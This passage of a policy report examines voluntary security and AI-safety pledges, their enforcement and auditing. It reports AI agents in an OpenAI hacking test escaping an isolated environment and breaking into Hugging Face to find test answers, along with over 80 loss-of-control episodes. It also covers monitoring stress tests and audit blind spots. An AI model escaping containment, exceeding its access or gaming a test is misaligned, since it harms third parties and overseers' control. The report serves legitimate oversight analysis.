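The better reports contain figures that a customer could use. AWS told The Record (*These major software firms took CISA's secure-by-design pledge*) that nearly 700,000 of its customers had enrolled in multi-factor authentication for the first time since April 2024. Okta, which sells login systems, said 91% of its customers' administrators used multi-factor authentication and set a target of 100%. Fortinet, a firewall maker, turned on automatic updates for its entry-level devices and said customers were installing more patches as a result, but gave no number.

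It is harder to tell whether the pledge caused any of this. Fortinet had eliminated default passwords and published a disclosure policy before it signed. Sophos already required multi-factor authentication for all users, and AWS described itself as "well aligned" with the goals on the day it signed. Microsoft had started its own security programme in 2023 after a series of damaging hacks. Snowflake had good reason to phase out password-only logins even without the pledge. In 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to get into the accounts of customers that had not turned on multi-factor authentication, and up to about 165 organisations may have been exposed.

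Cable claimed, more modestly, that the pledge helped companies make incremental improvements faster. This is plausible, because CISA held technical meetings where signatories presented their work to around 150 people, and a security manager who wants a budget can point to the company's public promise. But testing the claim would require comparing signatories with similar companies that did not sign, and nobody has done that.

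### The review that CISA planned

CISA says on its website that it does not enforce the pledge or verify that companies keep it. Cable said the agency would work with a civil-society organisation that could give an independent view of whether they did, because CISA should not be "both the convener and the arbiter". The agency also intended to publish its own data on disclosure policies and vulnerability records.

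No independent review appears to have followed, and CISA does not seem to have published its data. The people who would have arranged the review and the data release left the agency. Cable went in January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration. Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, the other two senior advisers on the programme, announced their departures in April, when the agency was losing staff and money. CyberScoop's *Multiple top CISA officials behind ‘Secure by Design’ resign* quoted the acting director as saying that CISA remained committed to the principles while its approach evolved. The name was still in use in July 2026, when *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (Jamison, 2026) reported that a CISA executive had described new guidance on disclosure as supporting the Secure by Design initiative.

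Lord and Zabierek first moved to a think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology (MeriTalk, *Former CISA Officials to Continue Secure by Design Efforts at IST*). On 9 November 2026 they launched a nonprofit. One of its aims is to measure the state of software security (Zabierek and Lord, 2026, *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*). They did not announce a review of the pledge's signatories.

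There is no public record of CISA removing or reprimanding a signatory for doing nothing. Cable had said that CISA would probably not remove any, because the public should be able to see who had failed to follow through. He expected the page of progress reports to make a company's silence obvious. But the page names only companies that reported, so a customer has to compare it with the list of signatories to find the silent ones. It also left out some companies that had reported, so a missing name doesn't prove that a company did nothing. Bugcrowd complained of a "troubling accountability gap" because many signatories had shared no tangible progress, but it did not name any of them.

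Outsiders could have checked at least two of the goals with little effort. Checking the disclosure policies would have taken 267 visits to company websites. Most of the work of checking vulnerability records is already done. Socket, a software security company, describes a public scorecard that rated the completeness of more than 23,000 records issued between February and August 2025. The average score across all issuing organisations was 77.4%. Anyone could compare the signatories' scores with everyone else's, as Edelman did for websites with TRUSTe's privacy seal, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

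### Britain's device code, before and after it became law

In October 2018 the British government published a voluntary code of practice for internet-connected consumer devices, such as cameras, baby monitors and smart speakers. Under the first three of its 13 guidelines, manufacturers should stop using default passwords, give people a public way to report security flaws and keep software updated.

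The guideline on reporting flaws is the easiest to check from outside, and Copper Horse, a security consultancy, has checked it every year. Its founder, David Rogers, helped to write the code. The researchers take manufacturers from the best-seller lists of online retailers around the world, then look for a way to report a vulnerability to each one. In *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025*, Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026) found one at 199 of 491 manufacturers. They regard a missing policy as a warning about the rest of a company's security, because it is one of the few signs visible from outside.

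| Year | Manufacturers with a way to report flaws |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% |
| 2019 | 13.3% |
| 2020 | 18.9% |
| 2021 | 21.6% |
| 2022 | 27.1% |
| 2023 | 24.0% |
| 2024 | 35.6% |
| 2025 | 40.5% |

The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 made modified versions of the first three guidelines legally binding from April 2024. Manufacturers may no longer sell devices with universal default passwords. They must publish a contact for reporting flaws and say when the person reporting can expect a reply. They must also tell buyers how long they will provide security updates, although the law sets no minimum period.

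The share rose by about 4.5 percentage points a year from 2022 to 2025, almost exactly the pace of the first four years, so the law does not seem to have sped it up. Measured from 2023, the share rose by 16.5 points in two years, more than in the previous five, but the 2023 figure was unusually low because the researchers had greatly expanded their sample that year. In 2022 they had projected from the existing trend that the share would be slightly under 40% in 2025, which is very close to what happened. The trend before the law was not entirely voluntary, though, because the government had been consulting on compulsory rules since 2019.

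Other results in the survey are better evidence that the law mattered. Since 2020 the researchers have also tracked the share of manufacturers that have a policy and give timelines for dealing with reports, as the Act requires. That share more than doubled in 2024, to about 21%, and reached 27.7% in 2025. Some companies' new policies mention the Act by name. The researchers also checked up to 15 of the most popular manufacturers at each of 15 retailers. At three British retailers, all the manufacturers checked had a policy. The Act also puts duties on retailers, which gives them a reason to drop suppliers that don't comply. Best-selling brands are likely to do better than the average manufacturer in any country, so the law is unlikely to be the only reason for this result.

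In 2025, 59.5% of manufacturers worldwide still gave people no way to report a flaw. Only 16 of the 68 manufacturers new to the sample did. Manufacturers can also drop their reporting policies, and Tefal, Rachio, Ruark and two Yamaha companies scored worse in 2025 than the year before. Panesar and colleagues estimate that at the current rate every manufacturer will have a policy by about 2040, but they expect the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which has similar requirements, to bring that date forward.

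Under the British law, each product comes with the manufacturer's own statement of compliance, and no third party has to test it, according to InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act*. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) can order a company to comply, stop selling a product or recall it, and ignoring such an order is a criminal offence, according to OPSS's *Consumer connectable product security regulations*. The law firm Cooley puts the maximum fine at £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, plus up to £20,000 a day while a breach continues.

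No fine under the Act appears to be public. OPSS groups the enforcement actions it has published since April 2025 under construction products and product safety, with no heading for the security of connected devices. In its *Regulations*, OPSS promises to be "pragmatic and proportionate" and to take account of how new the law is. Some companies may have fixed problems after a private warning, which would leave no public trace. But if OPSS never publicly penalises anyone, manufacturers may conclude that it isn't checking.

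### When a broken promise breaks the law

A company that ignores a voluntary pledge usually breaks no law. It can still be liable if the promise misled customers or investors, or if a customer wrote the promise into a contract.

The FTC, which brought the case against TRUSTe, polices deception in the United States. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions, and the FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. In 2020, for example, the FTC alleged that the video-call company Zoom had promised end-to-end encryption, which would have kept even Zoom from listening in, while holding the keys that let it do so. Zoom settled without paying a fine but agreed to an outside security assessment every two years. That requirement came only after the alleged deception had gone on for years.

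The FTC has used this power to enforce voluntary codes. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million over claims it had made to Safari users about tracking cookies. One charge was that Google had misrepresented its compliance with the Network Advertising Initiative's code of conduct, a set of privacy rules that advertising companies had written for themselves. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it could seek a fine here because an order from an earlier privacy case already barred Google from misstating its compliance with such programmes. The FTC has also acted against dozens of companies that falsely claimed to belong to voluntary programmes for protecting data from Europe. Those cases were easy to prove because the companies were missing from the official list or their membership had lapsed.

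Securities law protects investors from false statements that matter to the value of their shares. Its main test in cybersecurity involved SolarWinds, a Texas company whose network software Russian hackers used to break into US government agencies. The hackers hid malicious code in a software update that about 18,000 customers received before the attack was discovered in December 2020. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, alleging that a "Security Statement" on the company's website claimed strong password rules and access controls while internal messages described serious weaknesses in both.

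In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claims over the Security Statement proceed. He reasoned that the statement made specific factual claims and that investors could read it even though the company had written it for customers. He dismissed the claims over press releases, blog posts and podcasts because their general statements about the company's commitment to security were "puffery", the legal term for boasts too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025 and said that its decision to do so did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. No court ruled on whether the Security Statement was fraudulent. SolarWinds had separately agreed in 2022 to pay shareholders $26 million to settle a class action.

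If other courts follow the same reasoning, a promise to make a good-faith effort would probably count as puffery. But a false claim in a progress report that every administrator uses multi-factor authentication would be specific enough to support a lawsuit. A cautious company therefore has a reason to sign the pledge and publish nothing, because companies that report in detail take on most of the legal risk.

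Contract law can help enforce a pledge only if someone writes the promise into a contract. CISA's pledge is explicitly not legally binding, and a customer who was never a party to it would struggle to sue over it. However, a large buyer can ask a supplier to meet the same goals as a condition of purchase. Bright Defense suggests that buyers ask signatories which products the pledge covers, what evidence they have for each goal, and whether security features cost extra. A supplier that puts its answers in the contract is liable if they are false, although software contracts commonly cap the damages. Small customers rarely have the bargaining power to insist on such terms.

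No regulator, shareholder or customer appears to have brought a public case over the Secure by Design pledge itself. Google's case is the closest precedent, but it depended on an earlier order, and most signatories are not under one.

### The chemical industry's pledge

The chemical industry ran a similar programme for much longer, and researchers had independent data on what its members did. In December 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, killed thousands of people. The main US trade association for chemical manufacturers responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes on pollution, accidents, transport and relations with neighbours. Every member had to sign up. Members assessed their own progress and reported it to the association, which could expel companies that fell short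 but had not expelled any by the time researchers studied the programme.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. Since 1987 US law has required industrial plants to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. King and Lenox used the reports from about 3,600 plants for 1987 to 1996 and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They compared each plant's releases with those of similar-sized plants in the same line of business, then combined the results for each company to measure how much it polluted each year for its size and type.

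Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and on some measures more slowly. Releases were falling across the whole industry, so the association could truthfully report that its members' pollution was falling. King and Lenox could tell that the programme made no detectable difference only because they also had data on non-members. No one has comparable data on software companies that did not sign CISA's pledge.

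King and Lenox blame the lack of sanctions. The public tends to judge chemical companies as a group, so a member benefits from the programme's reputation whether or not it spends money on cleaner equipment. If members that fall short aren't expelled, the programme attracts companies that want the reputation without spending the money, the same adverse selection that Edelman found with TRUSTe, and members that had meant to improve have less reason to do so. In a later study of four trade-association programmes, Lenox and Jennifer Nash (2003) found that those without explicit sanctions attracted dirtier companies, while a forestry programme that expelled members for falling short did not.

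The study relies on releases that plants report themselves, and companies chose whether to join the programme, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data don't capture. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to correct for that choice, using plant data from 1988 to 2001. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

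The same two researchers found that Responsible Care did improve safety. In a separate 2013 study, they estimated that membership prevented about three industrial accidents a year for every 100 plants, a drop of more than two-thirds. This is probably because an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. A company that already wants to prevent accidents can use a shared code and other members' advice without the threat of punishment.

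The same reasoning might explain some of the better results in cybersecurity. AWS and Microsoft suffer when criminals break into their customers' accounts, so they already have a reason to keep a pledge on multi-factor authentication. Publishing a way to report flaws costs very little. In 2019 the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group, asked its signatories to work towards a vulnerability disclosure policy, and it later announced that two-thirds of them had one. The group counted its own members, but the figure is easy to check because anyone can look up a published policy. Pledges are likely to do much less where the improvement is expensive and the harm falls on someone else.

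In the 2000s, the chemical association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, stopped relying on its members' word and began requiring them to have independent auditors certify their management systems.

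## AI companies' safety pledges and whether they were kept

AI companies began making joint safety promises to governments in 2023. Most of these promises, like CISA's pledge, carry no penalties and have nobody appointed to check them. Outside researchers have checked some of them, and in November 2026 California sued one of the companies, partly over its public statements about safety.

| Pledge | Date | Companies | Main promises | Deadline |
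|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | 16 by July 2024 | Test models before release, guard them against theft, report on their abilities and risks | None |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | May 2024 | 20 eventually | Publish a safety framework and act on it | February 2025 |
| White House accord | September 2026 | 6 | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | None at first; since December, 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
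| Paris Call | November 2026 | 10 | Share information on risks and incidents, allow some independent testing | None |

### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. They promised to have staff and outsiders probe their models for dangerous abilities, a practice called red-teaming, and to share information about risks. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The other commitments covered rewards for people who report flaws, labels for AI-generated images and sound, public reports on each model, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate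 change.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights to the staff who need it. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on each indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the others with their colleagues. A company earned a point only if it had published enough evidence itself by the end of 2024, so press reports and leaks did not count.

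OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored 13%. The average is 54% in the conference paper's abstract, but 52% or 53% in other passages and versions.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, which cannot be right, because no company scored above two-thirds and five companies at two-thirds would bring the average to only 20.8%.) A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, since only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything and security teams have good reasons to keep their methods quiet. Some of the 11 barely develop models, and Meta was giving away the weights of its main ones. But Wang and colleagues point out that each of the three indicators on weights was met by at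 least one company, so companies can evidently publish something about how they protect them.

Other scores are probably too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Companies also got credit for any constructive step. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some child abuse from being detected.

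It is also unclear whether the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories scored 69% on average and the next eight 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. Several signatories of CISA's pledge had also met some of its goals before they signed.

Some shortfalls went beyond a lack of disclosure. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signatures, quoted the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who thought most companies technically met most of the commitments, but often weakly. OpenAI paid outsiders to report security flaws in its systems but excluded problems with the models themselves. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, an ability the commitments mention.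 Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor.

More recent scorecards have graded companies' general safety practices rather than these eight commitments. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an expert panel's grades for eight companies, the highest of which was a C+.

### Seoul and the safety frameworks

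At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a promise that was much easier to check. They agreed, as did four more later, to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to say which severe risks the company would test for and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

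Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs within about a week of the Paris summit's opening. By March 2025 the evaluation organisation METR counted 12 of the 20 signatories as having published a framework. Its list did not include Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu AI and five others.

Elon Musk's xAI is on METR's list, but it had published only a draft, which applied to unspecified future models. It promised a revised version within three months, missed that deadline, and published one in August 2025.

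No government publicly raised the matter. According to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, the Paris summit's programme included no follow-up with the companies that had promised frameworks. The organisers knew the signatories and the deadline, and could have read out a list of which companies had published theirs.

A framework published on time is not necessarily a good one. Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded the 12 frameworks in late 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52%. The criteria are stricter than anything the companies had agreed to in Seoul, so a low score is a criticism of the framework, not evidence that the company broke its pledge.

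In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and publishing details of the safety tests only weeks later. Google said it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model. The Seoul commitments include public transparency but set no deadline for it relative to a model's release, so each side could defend its reading.

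### Rewriting the frameworks

Companies can change the safety frameworks they write for themselves. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, preferring to handle it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. OpenAI also said it might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the danger. Google DeepMind similarly warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them too.

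Anthropic made the largest change. In its first framework, from September 2023, it promised to pause training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that promise in a new version on 24 February 2026, which separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic said that tests for dangerous abilities had proved more ambiguous than expected, that the political climate had moved against regulation, and that a single company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards without help from others. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. In return, it promised regular public reports on risk, with outside review in some cases.

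The argument about competitors may well be right, since one company's pause does little for the public if its rivals keep going. But if so, a pledge protects the public least when keeping it is expensive, which is also when King and Lenox's study of Responsible Care would predict failure. Both companies announced their changes, and neither needed anyone's permission.

### A disputed breach

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has legally required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Within weeks, OpenAI became the first company publicly accused of violating the law, over its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under the company's framework.

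The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the special safeguards that OpenAI's safety framework calls for when a model poses high cybersecurity risk (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its users or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI answered that it needed them only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said its tests and its internal safety group had found no such autonomy in the model.

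OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on approximate ones. Its defence therefore depended on its own interpretation of its rule and its own measurements. An accredited examiner could have settled both before release. The Midas Project had only public documents to work from, and California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

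### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a separate incident in July. During a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because they had reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test, according to KQED. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that SB 53 did not cover the incident and that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

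California sued OpenAI under older, more general law. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. The first, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, includes an allegation that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing. The second is that unsafe testing amounted to a public nuisance, which the state could prove even if OpenAI had never promised anything.

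Broken promises are thus part of the case, because Bonta calls OpenAI's assurances about safety deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his allegation that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of earlier escapes while telling the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight. OpenAI's statement about its testing is a factual claim about existing practice, much like the SolarWinds security statement over which a federal judge allowed a lawsuit to proceed. It would be harder to sue over a failure to honour the White House or Seoul commitments, because their wording is so loose.

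OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That count comes from OpenAI's own reports, and not all of the episodes were cyberattacks. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the state, the figure is higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and higher than outside researchers had found. OpenAI scored highest in Wang and colleagues' study of disclosures, yet outsiders learned a good deal about the company only after an official subpoenaed the information.

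The state wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 episodes once against both named OpenAI entities, the penalty would be $400,000. It could be far larger if the court instead counted every misleading statement or every person it reached. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the allegations.

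Florida acted before California, suing OpenAI in June for allegedly concealing the risks of ChatGPT and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

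### The pledges of autumn 2026

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 goes further than the 2023 commitments because it asks for an external auditor. The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

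President Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who picks the auditors or what standards they apply. NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force added dates, listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their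 work, so a company can meet the December requirement on auditing by signing a contract with an auditor it has chosen and will pay.

The terms of some government arrangements are not public. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the administration did not release the text of the rules for frontier models discussed at an August White House meeting. In September, a coalition asked for the text in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), arguing that Congress needed to see it before writing its own laws.

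The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) lists the signatories, citing the Canadian prime minister's office. The governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed, as did four civil-society groups and the companies Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Of the six companies in the White House accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed. The United States and China did not sign.

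The companies agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warning of serious incidents and shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Signatories also plan a public repository of risk assessments in a standard format, Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* reported. The repository could be the most useful part, since a common format would let outsiders compare models, which CISA's pledge did not make possible. However, the French presidency's announcement included neither a timetable nor sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

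The mix of signatories repeats a problem from 2023. Wang and colleagues had recommended addressing commitments to particular kinds of company, because a promise about guarding model weights has little relevance to a firm that trains no models. Synthesia makes video avatars and Black Forest Labs makes image generators, so promises about losing control of a model are much less relevant to them than to OpenAI.

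### When companies promise together

A shared pledge by all the leading companies could address Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause pledge, but competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. The claim is probably weak if it rests only on public statements, because American courts generally want evidence of an actual agreement, and executives who separately say similar things have not necessarily made one. The suit is at an early stage.

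Even a weak suit could make company lawyers more cautious. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The antitrust risk depends on what the companies promise. Agreeing to run the same safety tests or hire auditors restricts competition very little, but agreeing to train smaller models or release them later limits what customers can buy, which looks much more like the conduct antitrust law exists to stop. The accord, which all four defendants signed 11 days after the lawsuit, is the less risky kind, although it has the companies meet regularly to set standards.

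### The companies' case for pledges

Supporters of pledges value their speed and flexibility. Several people told Transformer in 2024 that voluntary commitments were a good first step because companies could act faster than legislators, and because policymakers could see early versions of possible rules in practice. Shannon Kellogg, a vice president at Amazon, said the White House commitments had become a foundation for work with governments around the world.

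The history of safety frameworks supports this. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and the Seoul summit spread the idea to other companies in May 2024. A California law signed in September 2025 then made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. Legislators could point to documents that companies had already written, which made it harder to argue that the requirement was unworkable. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law.

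Companies have also used voluntary agreements to argue for lighter regulation. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it signed the EU's code of practice for AI models or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. A year later, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said that SB 53, a California law it had lobbied against, should go further. An expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors.

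A law modelled on a pledge can have the same weaknesses. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, describes SB 53's requirement as little more than "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Developers still write their own standards and may change them, although they now face penalties for ignoring the version in force. Chris Painter of METR told Transformer in 2024 that voluntary testing could not be enough indefinitely, and that outside assessments would eventually need "teeth".

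## What an examiner of frontier AI could establish

Outside assessments can have the "teeth" that Chris Painter wants only if assessors can reach findings that are accurate and specific enough to act on. A laboratory that tests a coffee maker certifies one design, but an examiner of frontier AI could make a claim about a model, a system that people use, or the company that built both.

### Models, systems and companies

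A model is the set of weights that training produces. A system is what people use, which includes the model, the developer's standing instructions, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers, the tools the model can operate and the software that monitors it. The same model can run inside a public chatbot, a coding assistant that can delete files, and a version with fewer filters for one large customer. The organisation is the developer as a whole, including its computers, its security and the people who decide what to release.

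| Object | A statement an examiner could truthfully make | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model | This version failed a set of hacking tasks during three weeks of tests | Other versions, and what this one could do with better tools |
| System | The public chatbot's filters blocked a stated share of dangerous requests | The same model in other products, or in-house without the filters |
| Organisation | The company followed its own release rules in the cases sampled | The cases not sampled, and whether the rules are strict enough |

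Only an examination of the organisation covers models that customers never see. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes several such models, which finished training between July and October 2026 and which Anthropic was using in its own research. An examiner who tested only public products would have missed these models, as well as the internal test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In a January 2025 post listed among its *Updates*, METR argued that testing before release was not an adequate framework for managing AI risk.

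### Why passing tests does not show that a company manages risk

A capability test gives a model tasks, such as writing working attack code, and counts how often it succeeds. According to Brundage and colleagues, British and American government institutes have used such tests to find safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed. But a test that finds no problems supports a narrower claim than it seems to.

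Suppose an examiner sends a system 3,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent requests would be

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If an examiner sends a model *n* independent dangerous requests and each has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that none succeeds is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls below 5% once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. An examiner who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If users sent a million dangerous requests a month, up to 1,000 could still succeed. This estimate holds only if the test requests resemble the ones users send.

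A perfect test of one model would still leave most of the company unexamined. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways in which an auditor's accurate findings about one part of a company can give a wrong picture of the whole. The auditor may examine the best-behaved product while the company runs a riskier version internally. The company may keep the same model but connect a new tool or relax a filter, so that the results no longer apply to what people use. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may behave differently inside software that lets it take many steps by itself. The public interface may be secure while the storage for the weights is not, and someone who steals the weights can run the model without the safeguards. Thieves have already taken AI research from at least two frontier developers.

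A bad test result also does not prove that a developer is careless, because a model with alarming abilities may pose little risk if the developer controls it well.

Examiners can test a company's controls directly. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks stress-testing part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its agents. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, with a second tester from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new weaknesses that a capability test would not have revealed, because they were in the developer's supervision of its models.

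### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AAL) from 1 to 4. At higher levels, the auditor sees more, takes less on trust and can claim more.

| Level | Duration | Access | Taken on trust | What the auditor could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through the developer's interface, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | In three weeks of tests, no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks |
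| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the system's inner workings; samples of training and test logs; computing and incident records; staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rules for this model |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; safety-related messages as staff write them; authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | No hidden training runs above an agreed size |
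| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections and several independent teams | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

An AAL-1 audit can find glaring problems, such as an obvious gap between a company's policy and its documents. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other industries would not call such a limited examination an audit. At AAL-2 the auditor gathers most of the evidence directly and can catch sloppiness or a company that publishes only its best test results, but would probably not catch long-running concealment like that at PIP. When the stakes were extreme, a very suspicious outsider would not rely even on AAL-3. AAL-4 is modeled on the verification of arms control treaties and could be used to check an AI safety agreement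 between the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. For example, "leading" could mean any company that had, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. In January 2026 they guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, all with "very high uncertainty".

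Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain business from the proposal. The levels are still useful, mainly because each one comes with a list of what it cannot detect, which the CE mark on PIP implants did not have.

### No agreed pass mark

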